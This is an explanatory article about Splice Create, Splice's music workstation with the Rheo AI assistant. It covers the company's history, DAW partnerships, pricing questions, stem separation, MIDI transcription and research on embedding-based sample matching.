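# Splice Create: a free music workstation with a built-in AI assistant

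## Music workstations, samples and Splice before the launch

Splice Create is a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, arranging, editing and mixing music on tracks along a timeline. The New York company Splice released it in beta for the Mac in November 2026. According to Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026), it combines the company's catalogue of more than three million recorded sounds with virtual instruments, effects and an AI assistant, Rheo. For most of the thirteen years before the launch, Splice's customers worked in other companies' DAWs, and several of those companies now include the Splice library in their programs.

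### How a track comes together in a DAW

Suppose someone wants to make a short song at 120 beats per minute. An empty project shows a stack of horizontal lanes called tracks, with time running from left to right. The user drags a two-bar drum loop onto the first track and repeats it end to end. The loop is a sample, a short recording that its owner licenses for use in new music. Two bars of four beats last four seconds at this tempo. If the drummer originally played at 100 beats per minute, the recording lasts 4.8 seconds, and the DAW has to shorten it to four seconds without raising its pitch. Most DAWs do this automatically.

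The user can create the bassline without recording audio, by drawing notes on a grid or playing them on a keyboard. The DAW stores the notes as MIDI data, which lists which notes to play, when and how hard, but contains no sound. A virtual instrument turns that data into audio. The user can therefore correct a wrong note, or replace an upright bass with a synthesizer, without replaying the part. The drum loop is much harder to edit this way because its notes and sound are stored together in one recording.

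Virtual instruments often come as plug-ins, which are instruments or effects that run inside a DAW. Plug-ins follow shared formats such as AU and VST3, so a small company can sell the same plug-in to users of many different DAWs.

Next, the user records the vocal through a microphone. In Device, a free open-source DAW, the user can loop a section and sing it several times. Each pass becomes a separate take, and the user keeps the best one or joins the best parts of several. The user then adds effects. An equalizer might cut low rumble from the voice, a compressor evens out loud and quiet words, and reverb makes the singer sound as if they are in a room. Then the user mixes the tracks, which at its simplest means setting how loud each one is and where it sits between left and right.

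The last step is to export the song from the DAW, either as one audio file or as one file for each track. A file that holds a single part, such as the vocals or the drums, is called a stem. Software can also estimate the stems from a finished recording. Sound On Sound's *Ableton Live 12.3 beta now available* (2025) describes a feature in the DAW Ableton Live that splits a clip into vocals, drums, bass and everything else.

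These materials can be converted into one another more easily than their definitions suggest. In *Pro Tools* (2025), Rodgers began with a drum loop from Splice, filtered it to isolate the kick and the snare, and had the DAW convert those hits to MIDI. Rodgers then used the MIDI to trigger different drum samples, and applied the loop's timing to a synthesizer part. The final piece kept the loop's rhythm but none of the original recording.

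All of this takes many small operations, and Splice Create lets the user ask for some of them in ordinary language. Such assistants usually rely on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and then trained to follow instructions. A language model on its own only outputs text, so to move a fader or fetch a drum loop it needs a tool call, a structured request that makes a program carry out an action.

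Splice already offers tools of this kind to users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The *Splice* page in Anthropic's directory of add-ons lists five, including `describe_a_sound`, `create_stack` and `download_asset`. If a user asks for a dusty-sounding drum loop, the model can output the tool name `describe_a_sound` and a description to search for. Splice's server runs the search and returns the results to the model, which can present them or make another call to download one.

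A fixed list of tools limits what the user can ask for. In *DAWZY*, Elkins, Singh and colleagues instead had a language model write code to edit projects in REAPER, a DAW that people can control with scripts. The system reads the current state of the project and turns a request as vague as "warm the vocals" into specific edits, which it explains. The user can reverse these edits, which matters because two producers may well disagree about what a warm vocal is.

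### What Splice sells

Steve Martocci and the sound engineer Matt Aimonetti started Splice in 2013. Its first product was a service for storing and sharing DAW projects, not for selling sounds, and Splice (2013) announced a private beta that October. The service worked alongside musicians' existing DAWs. It backed up each project online, tracked every change and identified the samples and plug-ins the project depended on. Musicians could share the parts with a few collaborators, or with anyone who wanted to make a remix. The announcement compared this to revealing the "source code" of a piece of music.

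In June 2015, Splice launched Splice Sounds, the business that made it large, with more than 500,000 samples from companies such as Loopmasters (Splice, 2015). Subscribers could listen to as many samples as they liked, and each month they received credits to spend on downloads. Before this, a producer who wanted one snare drum often had to buy a whole pack, and Splice's *The future of Music Creation Is here* presents the sale of single sounds as the service's main novelty. The licence is royalty-free and perpetual, so subscribers may use downloaded samples in new music, including music for sale, without owing a further fee each time a song sells or streams. They also keep their downloads after they cancel. The musicians who record the samples earn money when subscribers use them.

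By 2018 Splice's library had passed two million sounds, partly because the company had bought other sample businesses, including Sample Magic and That Sound. It now has more than three million. That is too many to browse by ear, and much of Splice's later work went into search. In 2019 it released Similar Sounds, which finds close matches for a given sample. Create mode followed in 2023 and combines samples that fit together. Despite its name, it is a different product from the 2026 DAW.

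Splice does not publish full accounts, but some figures came out when it bought the British company Spitfire Audio in April 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio for a reported $50m* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Splice had more than $100 million in yearly revenue and about 600,000 paying subscribers. That comes to roughly $14 per subscriber per month. Rodgers lists the price of the full library as $12.99 a month, so subscriptions probably account for most of the revenue. Spitfire Audio's *Supercharging creativity* (2025) puts the Splice community at over 10 million people and its downloads at a million a day. If the two sets of figures are comparable, only about one user in seventeen pays.

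Splice also has a smaller business selling other companies' software. Under its rent-to-own scheme, customers pay for a plug-in or a DAW in instalments until they own it. Splice was helping to sell DAWs this way some years before it had its own.

Spitfire Audio makes sampled instruments. Its engineers record musicians note by note, and the software plays back the matching recording when it receives a MIDI note. Its catalogue includes recordings of the BBC Symphony Orchestra and work with the film composer Hans Zimmer. Splice did not disclose what it paid for Spitfire, but the Financial Times put the price at about $50 million. Spitfire kept its chief executive, Olivier Robert-Murphy, who now reports to Splice's chief executive, Kakul Srivastava. Spitfire's co-founder Paul Thomson promised that the company would keep selling perpetual licences, so composers would not have to move to a subscription.

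Splice had already bought Audiare, the maker of a synthesizer called Astra, and offered Astra to its subscribers before it bought Spitfire, so Music Business Worldwide is not quite right to call the Spitfire purchase Splice's entry into the plug-in sector. But Spitfire gave Splice far more material. In October 2025, about five months after the deal, Splice released a plug-in called INSTRUMENT, built on Spitfire's LABS collection. Splice Create includes the same instruments. A sample library can supply the drum loop in the example above, but the MIDI bassline needs an instrument to play it, so a company that wants to offer a whole DAW needs instruments as well as samples.

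### Into other companies' DAWs

For years, Splice subscribers found sounds in the company's desktop application and dragged them into their DAW. Srivastava told MusicRadar, in *Studio One becomes the first DAW to integrate Splice* (2024), that producers often had "Splice open right next to" their DAW, and that the company had begun to ask how it could get closer. In *Where creativity meets workflow*, a letter to Splice customers, Srivastava called putting Splice inside the DAW "the natural step".

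Splice's first big partnership came from a conversation between Srivastava and Andy Mooney, then chief executive of the guitar maker Fender. Srivastava told MusicRadar that the two were looking for something to do together and settled on PreSonus, the Fender subsidiary that makes the DAW Studio One. Studio One Pro 7 came out on 9 October 2024 with the Splice library built in. Users could search the library, hear a sample and place it in a project without leaving the program. With a feature called Search with Sound, they could also select a passage of their own music and have Splice suggest sounds to match its key, tempo and timbre. People without a subscription got a few thousand free samples.

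PreSonus and MusicRadar both had reason to call this a first, since Studio One brought the whole search process inside the DAW, but Splice already had links with other DAWs. MusicTech's *Splice*, an index of its coverage, includes an older headline about an arrangement with the DAW Bitwig Studio that covered rent-to-own sales and "Splice library integration". From November 2022, Splice's mobile app could also export a set of matching samples as an Ableton Live project.

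Pro Tools followed on 18 June 2025. Its maker, Avid, sells it mainly to professional studios and people who work on film and television sound. Rodgers thinks Pro Tools has long handled sample libraries poorly, and its older browser could only search files on the user's own drives. The Splice tab partly fixed this by adding 2,500 free samples and letting users hear a loop in the project's tempo and key before committing to it. Rodgers was impressed by Search with Sound but noted that its matches come from the full catalogue, so in practice it requires a Splice subscription. Many Pro Tools users already pay Avid every month, and Rodgers expected some to resent "a subscription within a subscription".

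That complaint also explains why the arrangement suits Splice. The free samples introduce people to its service when they need a sound, and the DAW maker brings those people in. Splice announced a test version for Ableton Live on 3 September 2025, and Mixdown's *Ableton Live 12.3 drops overnight with stem separation and Splice integration* (2025) reported the finished release in late November, as a free update for everyone who owned Live 12. By then, three major DAWs had added Splice in little more than a year.

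Each of those integrations depended on another company's agreement and engineering. The Splice Sounds Plugin, which Splice released in public beta on 3 April 2026, largely avoids that because it comes in AU and VST3 formats for Mac and Windows and can run in DAWs whose makers have no deal with Splice. It also introduced Variations, an AI tool that makes altered versions of a sample. But Splice advised users of Ableton Live, Pro Tools and Fender Studio Pro (formerly Studio One) to stay with the direct integrations, which it said offered a better workflow and a changing selection of free sounds.

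### A supplier with a DAW of its own

Seven months later Splice had a DAW too. Ableton, Avid and Fender now carry the library of a company that competes with them for at least some users. Splice's DAW is a beta that runs only on the Mac, so it is hard to judge how much they compete. A studio that records orchestras in Pro Tools has little reason to switch, but someone choosing a first DAW might choose Splice's, especially if they already pay for Splice and would find the library, instruments and tutorials in one place.

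Synthtopia's report on the launch includes no comment from any of the three companies. Splice has not asked customers to abandon their existing software. In April it advised them to keep using the partners' integrations, and Synthtopia notes that Splice Create users can export their audio for further work in another DAW, so a song might begin in Splice Create and end in Ableton Live. However, the bassline from the earlier example would arrive in Live as a recording, and the user could no longer swap its instrument or correct a note as easily as in the original MIDI.

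The risk in this arrangement falls mostly on the DAW makers. A subscriber pays Splice for the library whether they take a drum loop from inside Live or Splice Create, but Ableton could lose an upgrade sale if that subscriber switches to Splice Create. Ableton could respond by removing the Splice browser from Live, but that would make Live slightly worse, and its users would still have the Sounds plug-in.

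DAW makers have also added features that overlap with Splice's business. Sound On Sound reports that Fender Studio Pro 8.1 adds AI tools from Moises Studio that can create backing parts to suit the user's music. A producer who gets a usable guitar part that way has less need to search Splice for a loop.

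## What Splice Create does

Splice Create runs standalone, without Ableton Live, Pro Tools or any other DAW. When Synthtopia reported the launch on 7 November 2026, the beta ran only on the Mac. Splice plans Windows and web versions, but Synthtopia gives no dates for them. Many existing customers can't use Create yet, since the Sounds plug-in that Splice released in April also runs on Windows 10 and later.

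Users can load VST plug-ins from other companies, so they can keep using synthesizers and compressors they already own. Synthtopia does not mention AU, Apple's plug-in format, which matters to anyone with AU-only plug-ins. A web page normally cannot run plug-ins installed on the user's computer, so a project that relies on one would probably need a substitute, such as a recording of that track, before it could play in the web version.

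### What it costs

The only price in Synthtopia's report is an introductory $9.99 a month for a plan called Create Pro. The name "Pro" implies that there is also a free or cheaper version. A free version would make sense for Splice, which could earn money from the samples people download while using it. But Synthtopia does not specify what users get for free or what Pro adds.

Splice's list of subscription plans, *Everything you need to finish your next release*, offers weak evidence that exporting from the new DAW costs money. The $19.99-a-month Creator plan includes "Export your tracks from Splice Create", and the $12.99 Sounds plan does not. If that line refers to the new DAW, some users may have to pay to export songs they build in it. The line could just as easily refer to Create mode, the older tool, which Splice's *Smarter tools. Smoother sessions* describes as a way to layer loops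 in a browser without a DAW. The list may also be out of date, since it does not mention Create Pro and still describes the Splice integration in Ableton Live 12.3 as a beta, although Ableton released that version in November 2025. Splice has also published the same page without the export line.

Create Pro probably does not replace a sample subscription. Sounds subscribers get about 100 downloads a month, and Creator subscribers get about 200, plus more than 1,000 presets for the INSTRUMENT plug-in. If Create Pro came with 100 downloads, it would cost three dollars less than the Sounds plan and also include a DAW. If it is an add-on, someone who wants both Create Pro and the Sounds plan would pay $22.98 a month, more than the Creator plan costs.

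It is also unclear when a sample in Splice Create uses a credit. In other DAWs, Splice's Bridge plug-in lets people hear samples in their project's key and tempo for free, then uses one credit for each sample they keep. Splice Create may work the same way. The timing matters more with an AI assistant, which can try out sounds quickly. If it placed 20 basslines in a project and each one used a credit, a Sounds subscriber would use a fifth of their monthly allowance to choose one bassline.

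### Tools for audio and notes

Splice Create has several AI tools that work on the music itself. One finds samples that suit a project's tempo, key and harmony, and another makes altered versions of a sample. The rest separate recordings into parts, turn audio into notes, or generate new notes.

Stem separation estimates the parts of a mixed recording. A common method first measures how strong the sound is at each frequency from moment to moment. A neural network, trained on songs whose separate tracks are available, then estimates how much of the sound at each frequency and moment belongs to each part. Around 100 Hz, for example, it might assign 80 per cent to the bass and 20 per cent to the kick drum, and the software sets the level in each stem to match. When the estimate is wrong, the kick remains faintly audible in the bass stem. Other systems generate the separated waveforms directly.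 Synthtopia does not give Splice's method or list the stems that users get.

The number of stems affects which instruments a user can adjust separately. Sound On Sound's *n-Track Studio gains stem separation* describes a tool in another DAW, n-Track Studio, that makes the same four-way split as Ableton Live. This split puts guitar and piano together in the "everything else" stem, so the user cannot turn down the piano without also turning down the guitar. Apple (2025) added separate guitar and piano stems to its DAW, Logic Pro. If Splice Create offers only four stems, it will be less useful for dense arrangements. Splice's royalty-free licence covers its own samples, and separating the vocal from someone else's record does not give the user the right to release it.

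Audio-to-MIDI transcription takes a recording and returns notes. A user could hum a bassline, convert it to MIDI and have a virtual bass play it. To do this, the software has to estimate when each note starts and ends, how loud it is, and its pitch. For a single melody, the pitch calculation is simple. If the lowest frequency of the note, which normally determines the pitch we hear, is $f$ hertz, then its MIDI number is

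$$n = 69 + 12\log_2(f/440)$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. A hum at 110 Hz gives 45, which is an A. At 107 Hz the singer is a little flat, but the result is 44.52, and rounding still produces the A. At 106 Hz it falls to 44.36, and the software writes a G sharp. Transcription therefore corrects small errors in tuning and turns larger ones into wrong notes, which the user can drag back into place.

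Chords are harder to transcribe because each note also sounds at multiples of its lowest frequency, and the multiples from different notes overlap. Mistakes can also carry over from one tool to the next. If someone separates the bass from a finished song and then transcribes it, faint kick drum sounds left in the stem may show up as extra low notes. Transcription can also lose distinctive details of a performance, such as a slide between two notes or the rasp of a voice. Rodgers's experiment in Pro Tools, which turned a drum loop into MIDI, worked well partly because Rodgers only wanted to keep the timing of the hits.

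Splice Create can also generate MIDI for drum patterns, melodies, basslines and chord progressions. Synthtopia does not explain what the user has to supply, which could be a written description, a key, chords already in the project, or some combination. The user can correct the result note by note, as with any MIDI part.

The instruments from Splice's INSTRUMENT plug-in can play these notes. The plug-in also has a feature called Craft, which lets a musician play a sample from the catalogue, such as a vocal fragment, across a keyboard. Splice's *Make it till you make it* presents Craft as part of INSTRUMENT, and Synthtopia does not mention it among the DAW's features. If the DAW includes Craft, a user could generate a melody and play it with a vocal sample.

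The MIDI generator overlaps with the MIDI patterns that Splice already sells in its catalogue for up to three credits each. A user who can generate a decent chord progression inside the DAW has less reason to buy one.

Synthtopia mentions only audio export and does not specify whether users can export each track as a separate file. Separate files would matter to anyone planning to send the song to a mixing engineer, who can do little to adjust the balance of a single finished recording.

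### Rheo and Point Mode

Rheo is meant to help with choosing sounds, production techniques and operating the DAW. Synthtopia describes its help as "context-aware", which suggests it can access at least some information about the open project. A user might ask why the kick drum seems to vanish whenever the bass plays, and get advice. They might also tell the program, by voice or text, to group the drum tracks, and it would do so. Synthtopia lists voice and text commands separately from Rheo, but both are probably parts of the same system.

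The idea of an assistant predates Splice Create. Srivastava told MusicRadar in 2024 that the Studio One integration let Splice "almost be an assistant to the producer". Later, Splice's *The future of music is ours for the making* listed the company's research lab projects, including a "Creative Assistant" beta that offered "creative and technical guidance". The list also included Variations, which Splice has since released, and Play, a tool for turning a sound into a playable preset, which looks like an early form of Craft. Rheo may well have come out of the lab in the same way. If so, the main addition is that it can now change the project on request as well as give advice about it.

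Point Mode is for users who want to learn to do a task themselves. Its interactive tutorials guide them through the interface and demonstrate production techniques step by step. Someone who wants reverb on a vocal could ask Rheo to add it, whereas Point Mode would presumably show them where to find the effect and guide them through adding it and adjusting the settings.

Synthtopia does not say whether these lessons use the user's own song or a prepared example, or whether Splice's staff wrote them in advance. A prewritten lesson is more likely to be accurate because someone can check it before release, but it cannot account for problems in the user's song, such as a vocal that already has too much reverb. A lesson that an AI model generates for the user's project could, but it might direct a beginner to a button that does not exist.

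### One spoken request, step by step

Suppose a user has a project at 120 beats per minute in A minor, with tracks for kick drum, snare, hi-hats, electric piano and vocal. The user says, "Group the drums, add reverb and find a bassline that fits." Synthtopia reports that users can give commands like this but does not describe how the assistant carries them out, so the following account is an inference from how similar assistants work.

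A voice assistant first has to turn speech into text, unless its underlying model can take in speech directly. This is difficult in a music studio because the song may be playing through loudspeakers at the same time. Revocalize, which makes an assistant for Logic Pro, lets people type a command, say the wake phrase "Hey Revo", or hold down a key while they speak. Holding down the key is more dependable than the wake phrase when someone is singing in the room.

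Next, the language model needs a description of the project. The program can supply this as text that lists the tempo, the key, and each track's name and contents. In this example, the names show which tracks are drums. Track names in real projects are often less clear. If the hi-hats are on a track called "Audio 3", a model that receives only the names could leave them out of the group. To avoid that, the program would have to analyse the sound or keep a record of where it came from. Splice has an advantage when the hi-hats are one of its own samples, because its catalogue already labels them.

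The model then has to work out what the user wants. "Add reverb" could mean reverb on the drums, the vocal or the whole song, though the word order of the request suggests the drums. Reverb on the whole drum group would also affect the kick, which tends to make the low end muddy, and many producers would put it only on the snare. A good assistant might ask the user, or add a small amount and explain what it did.

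After that, the model can output its tool calls. With invented names, they might look like this:

```
group_tracks(tracks: ["Kick", "Snare", "Hats"], name: "Drums")
add_effect(track: "Drums", effect: "reverb", amount: 15%)
find_samples(type: "bass loop", key: "A minor", tempo: 120)
```

The program has to group the three drum tracks before it can add reverb to the group, because grouping creates the shared channel they run through. The third call only returns a list of candidates, so the model needs another call to place one of them on a new track. The DAW then stretches it to the project's tempo if necessary.

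A request to "find" a bassline sounds like a catalogue search, but Splice Create could also generate one as MIDI. Either way, a bassline can have the right key and tempo and still not fit. In a demonstration, Melosurf, a voice assistant for Ableton Live, found that a part felt stiff because its notes landed exactly with the kick. It suggested moving some notes off the beat and varying their strength. A search by key and tempo alone would miss a problem like that.

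If everything works, the user ends up with a drum group, a reverb effect and a new bass track. Synthtopia reports that the AI tools produce editable audio and MIDI, so the user can turn down the reverb or delete the bassline and keep everything else. Being able to undo each change separately, as in DAWZY, a research system that edits REAPER projects, would also help, but Synthtopia does not mention whether Splice Create allows this.

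Splice makes both Rheo and the DAW, so Rheo can probably use the program's internal functions directly. That should be faster than clicking through menus and less likely to break when the interface is updated. The assistants from Revocalize and Melosurf have to control a DAW that another company made. Revocalize's assistant operates Logic Pro's menus and buttons through Apple's accessibility features. To create a track, it opens a dialog box, selects the type, sets the name and clicks "Create". Melosurf's assistant is an add-on for Live that sends commands through Live's programming interface. MusicRadar's *Is this the future of the DAW?* quotes its creator's description of it as "a website embedded inside a Max for Live device".

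Synthtopia does not name the language model behind Rheo. Splice offers tools for people who use Claude elsewhere, but these aren't evidence that Rheo runs on Claude. The tools use MCP, a shared standard for giving AI models access to outside software, which works with models from many companies. Splice could also use several models for Rheo, with a small one for simple commands and a larger one for advice.

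Musicians with unreleased songs care where their work is processed. Revocalize sends only the text of a command to its servers and keeps audio, MIDI and project files on the user's computer. Rheo may need to send more, at least when it looks for sounds to match a recording. Splice promises on its plans page never to train AI on customers' work, but that promise doesn't cover what leaves their computers or how long the company keeps it.

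Running a language model also costs money each time someone uses it. During its beta, Revocalize limits each account to three requests a minute, 50 a day and 100 a month, so two days at the daily limit would use up the month's requests. A producer who relied on an assistant for routine work would find that very limiting. Splice may have put a similar limit on free users of Rheo and a higher one on Create Pro, which would be one explanation for a monthly fee.

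### Can Rheo make a whole track?

Synthtopia writes that Splice designed the program to help producers develop their skills as they work on music, "rather than simply generating finished tracks". This matches Splice's public position. *Make it till you make it* states that the company's tools require the user to be "an active participant, not a passenger", and Decoder titled its interview with the company's CEO *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on why push-button AI is “insulting” to musicians*.

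Splice Create's features allow for more than that position suggests. It can generate drums, a bassline, chords and a melody, play them with built-in instruments, find matching loops, group tracks and apply effects. Those are most of the operations needed for a simple instrumental. Choosing loops can also be a large share of the work on a professional record. Decoder describes Sabrina Carpenter's hit "Espresso" as composed "almost entirely out of Splice loops". The song still needed lyrics, Carpenter's vocal, and someone to decide which loops to use and where. But an assistant that can find and place loops is already doing part of a producer's work.

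Splice advertises speed on its plans page with a quote from the music act Kususa: "And that's how you do a song in 10 minutes on Splice." This need not contradict the talk of active participation, since an experienced producer can make many decisions in ten minutes, though a beginner who accepts the first suggestion every time could finish just as quickly and decide very little.

A user could very likely get a rough instrumental out of Splice Create by asking for each part separately, such as the drums and then the bass. It is much less certain that Rheo can make one from a single request, such as "make me a two-minute house track". It would have to plan an introduction, a build-up and a drop, carry out dozens of tool calls, and detect when two parts clash. Language models can plan long sequences of actions, so the obstacle may be how Splice chooses to limit Rheo. Splice could have it stop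 after each part and ask the user to pick, or have it refuse such requests.

Synthtopia's article has a picture of the program and a list of features, but no video or audio of Rheo at work, so every operation in the example above is reported but not demonstrated. The claims about sample search and instruments are easier to believe, because Splice's earlier products already had a working sample search and a range of instruments. Stem separation and transcription are well established in other DAWs, so Splice's versions probably work at least to some degree, though their quality could be poor. The claims about the assistant are harder to trust, because it has to choose the right tracks and settings in projects that Splice's engineers have never seen.

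There were still few independent tests of the beta in early December 2026. A useful test would include badly named tracks, vague requests and a song with some unusual chords, and would count how often the user had to correct the result. For Melosurf, MusicRadar had a video to judge. It showed the assistant opening one of Live's synthesizers and adjusting it to make a "nice plucky lead" within seconds, which the writer thought sounded "half decent".

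## How Splice finds samples that fit together

Splice has to suggest samples that fit unfinished songs nobody at Splice has heard, such as a bassline that suits a song's drums, chords and vocal. It worked on this problem for years before it released its own DAW. Most of what it has said publicly about its solution concerns Create mode, the 2023 tool. The sample search in Splice Create probably grew out of the same work.

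### Building a Stack

When Create mode opened to subscribers in June 2023, users first chose one of 12 styles, such as Night Rave or Retro Synth. Splice then assembled a Stack, a set of matching loops with up to eight layers. Engadget's *Splice Create uses AI to find samples that work with any loop* calls this first version "a complete roll of the dice", because it returned four loops and users could do little more than replace the ones they disliked. CoSo, a phone app Splice released in 2022, worked in much the same way. Users swiped right on a layer to replace it with another loop that suited the rest.

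Splice soon gave users more control over the starting point. From October 2023, subscribers could build a Stack around any of 1.4 million loops in the catalogue, according to Splice's *Find your spark in seconds*. Engadget noted that loops longer than eight bars did not work. In December, Splice replaced the 12 styles with familiar genres such as House, Pop and Trap, because users had found the original names too vague. MusicRadar's *Give Splice one of your own loops* describes another added feature, which finds sounds to go with a loop the user uploads.

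A finished Stack can be exported to any DAW as stems already adjusted to the right pitch and speed. Subscribers can also download the original samples, or open the Stack directly in Ableton Live or Studio One with its volume levels intact.

In *What's next*, a letter dated 28 June 2023, Splice chief executive Kakul Srivastava wrote that users had saved over 200,000 Stacks in a few weeks of testing. The figure shows that many people tried the tool. It is weaker evidence that they found it useful, since saving a Stack is free and Srivastava did not say how many Stacks users exported or turned into songs.

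### Distance as compatibility

Alejandro Koretzky, then Splice's head of AI and audio science, said his team had found a way to represent sound so that "distances equal compatibility", according to MusicTech's *Splice's new AI-powered "Create" feature helps you kickstart your track-making*. Researchers call this an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sound so that software can compare sounds by distance.

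Here is an invented example with only two numbers per sound. A drum loop sits at (0,0), bass A at (1,1) and bass B at (3,4). Their distances from the drums are

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$$

so the program suggests bass A. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, and no single one has to mean anything a musician would recognise, such as "brightness" or "key".

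Splice's *An interview with Alejandro Koretzky on the vision behind CoSo* explains that each new layer has to fit the whole Stack. One simple way to check the fit is to measure each candidate's distance from the middle of the sounds already chosen. Suppose the user adds bass A to the drums, which puts the middle at (0.5, 0.5), and the catalogue has synthesizer pads at (−1.5, 0) and (2, 0). The first pad is closer to the drums alone, at a distance of 1.5 against 2. But the second is closer to the middle of the drums and bass, at 1.6 against 2.1, so adding the bass changes which pad comes first.

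Splice has not confirmed that it averages sounds this way, but Rockman (2026), in *Reflector*, describes a free music program that does something similar. When Rockman replayed 24 composing sessions, only about 27 per cent of the final top ten suggestions matched those for the first sample alone.

Matching key and tempo is a separate job. To fit an A minor loop into a C minor project, the software raises it by three semitones, which multiplies every frequency by $2^{3/12}\approx 1.19$, and adjusts its length to suit the tempo. The loop can still clash with the other parts, for instance if it changes chord while they hold theirs. Koretzky said that CoSo works from the audio, not from labels for key and tempo, and that it models harmony and rhythm.

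In the December 2023 update, Splice's Bridge plug-in could play a Stack at the tempo of the user's DAW project but could not shift it into the project's key. The loops suited one another but could still clash with the song, so Splice advised users to choose a starting sample in the right key.

Distance also has a geometric limitation. If two basslines each lie 1 unit from the drums, they can be at most 2 units from each other, so they must count as fairly compatible. Yet two independent basslines played at once usually sound muddy. A program can avoid this by allowing only one bass layer. CoSo does use basic labels for instruments, although Splice describes them as a way to give users more choice.

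### Learning from finished songs

Training a compatibility model requires many examples of sounds that go together. Few people have the patience to rate thousands of pairs, so researchers usually assume that parts from the same song fit together.

In *Neural Loop Combiner*, Chen, Smith and Yang (2020) used software to extract loops from 3,508 hip-hop songs and found 16,069 pairs that had played at the same time. They made bad pairs by either combining loops from different songs or spoiling a good pair, for instance by playing one of its loops backwards. They then trained two kinds of neural network. One placed each loop in an embedding space, and the other took both loops as input and scored the pair directly.

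In one test, each network ranked 100 loops by how well they fitted a given loop. The best embedding network put the loop's original partner in the top ten 27 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the best combination network and 10 per cent for guessing. But 116 listeners preferred the combination network's choices, rating them 4.0 out of 5 for how well the loops matched, against 3.15 for the pairs from the original songs. The embedding networks' choices scored about the same as the original pairs. The listening test used only six starting loops, so its exact scores may not hold for other music, but it suggests that a network that is better at finding the producer's original choice won't necessarily pick loops that listeners think match better.

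Splice probably uses distances because they are faster, even if scoring combinations works better. A catalogue of 1.4 million loops contains about 980 billion possible pairs. An embedding network only has to process each loop once, and after that the software compares lists of numbers.

Ciranni, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *COCOLA*, trained an embedding model on songs whose stems were available separately. They took five-second excerpts and made two partial mixes from each, perhaps guitar in one and drums in the other. The model had to match each first mix with its partner among the second mixes in the batch. If $s(k,j)$ is the model's score for first mix $k$ and second mix $j$, the training process tries to reduce

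$$-\log \frac{e^{s(k,k)}}{\sum_j e^{s(k,j)}}$$

With two candidates, if the true partner scores 2 and the other scores 0, the fraction is 0.88. Raising the true partner's score or lowering the other's moves the fraction towards 1 and the loss towards zero. Over many examples, parts that belong together end up with high scores.

On songs from a dataset not used in training, the model chose the right partner from two candidates 94 per cent of the time. With 64 candidates it was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for random guessing. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with ratings from 41 listeners, accounting for about 29 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The model can therefore reject a bad match fairly reliably, but it is a rough guide to which of several decent matches people will like.

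COCOLA has since become a common way to evaluate software that generates accompaniments. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (2025) and *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (2026) both use it to score how well a generated part fits the music.

A general-purpose audio embedding may not do the same job. In *AutoMashup*, Delabaere, Miqueu and colleagues (2025) used two such models, CLAP and MERT, to compare vocals and backing tracks from 21 pop songs. CLAP's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with COCOLA's scores, and MERT's had −0.02. The sample is small, and COCOLA is an imperfect measure of fit. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) is more favourable to these models and proposes a measure of fit that uses CLAP without extra training.

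Another approach is to tell the model which instrument is missing. In *Stem-JEPA*, Riou, Lattner and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 20,000 multitrack recordings. Given a partial mix and an instrument category, such as bass, the model predicts the embedding of the missing part. The software then looks for real recordings with embeddings near that prediction. This also avoids the problem of the two basslines, because the prediction depends on the role the new part has to fill.

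In a test with 600 stems from 150 songs, the model ranked the correct stem first 33 per cent of the time. When 23 people rated stems that the model had chosen from the wrong song, these scored about twice as high as random stems of the same instrument and only a little below the originals. Many of the model's "errors" were therefore good musical suggestions. Drums did especially well, probably because one drum part can suit many songs. *Zero-shot Musical Stem Retrieval with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Riou, Gagneré and colleagues, 2024) followed up with a model that lets the user name any instrument in words. On a larger and more varied collection, the new model ranked the correct stem first 22 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the older one.

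Splice has not published comparable results for its own system, or said how many numbers its embeddings contain or how it obtains matching pairs. When Koretzky outlined CoSo in 2022, he said he could not give more detail. Splice has said that it trains its AI on its own catalogue. Loops for sale don't come with a finished song that shows what fits, but musicians often record several loops for one pack, so loops from the same pack could serve as examples of matching pairs.

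### Searching with the user's own music

Samples can fit together without sounding alike. Splice's Similar Sounds tool helps someone who has found a snare that is almost right, but not someone who needs a bassline to go with that snare.

Rockman measured how far the two can diverge, using a hand-made table that scores each musical interval. A minor third gets 0.7, a fifth 0.6, a whole tone −0.3 and a tritone −0.8. If one loop plays C and E equally loudly, a bass playing A forms a minor third and a fifth with them, which average 0.65. A bass playing B flat forms a whole tone and a tritone, which average −0.55. The table is crude, since a bass playing G sharp would score 0.7, more than the A, although it forms an augmented chord that many listeners would find unsettled.

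Across Rockman's library of 631 samples, this scoring ranked sounds almost in reverse order of similarity, partly because of the table itself. But when Rockman trained an embedding to imitate the table's scores, its first suggestion was among the ten samples most similar to the query in 79 per cent of searches. Good matches at the top of a list may therefore be very similar to the original sound.

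To use Search with Sound in the Sounds plug-in, the user plays the song while a second plug-in captures eight bars from one track, a group or the whole mix. The user can then filter Splice's suggestions by instrument. In Ableton Live, the tool also accepts MIDI and returns up to 50 results. Splice's *How to use "Search with Sound" in Ableton Live 12.3+* says that the AI prioritises "compatibility and similarity", so its rankings may combine the two. MusicRadar's *WAVS launches "first-of-its-kind" AI-powered sample discovery tool, AI Sample Finder* describes Search with Sound as a search for compatible sounds and contrasts it with the similarity search in Loopcloud, a rival service.

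It matters whether a user captures one track or the whole mix. In *Retrieving Individual Stems from Music Mixtures with Slot Embeddings*, Braun, Fan and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 2,068 stems for the individual parts of a mix. A system that turned a three-part mix into one embedding put the right stem first 24 per cent of the time. Its highest possible score was 33 per cent, because it produced only one ranked list for all three parts. The researchers' own system makes up to four embeddings, one for each part it detects, and reached 57 per cent. With the isolated stem as the query, the figure rose to 75 per cent.

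Those experiments tested similarity, so they apply only partly to a search for compatible sounds. They still support Splice's advice to capture the full mix for broad recommendations and a single track to find something that complements it. A producer who wants percussion that fits tightly with the bass should probably capture the bass alone.

### From a sentence to a Stack

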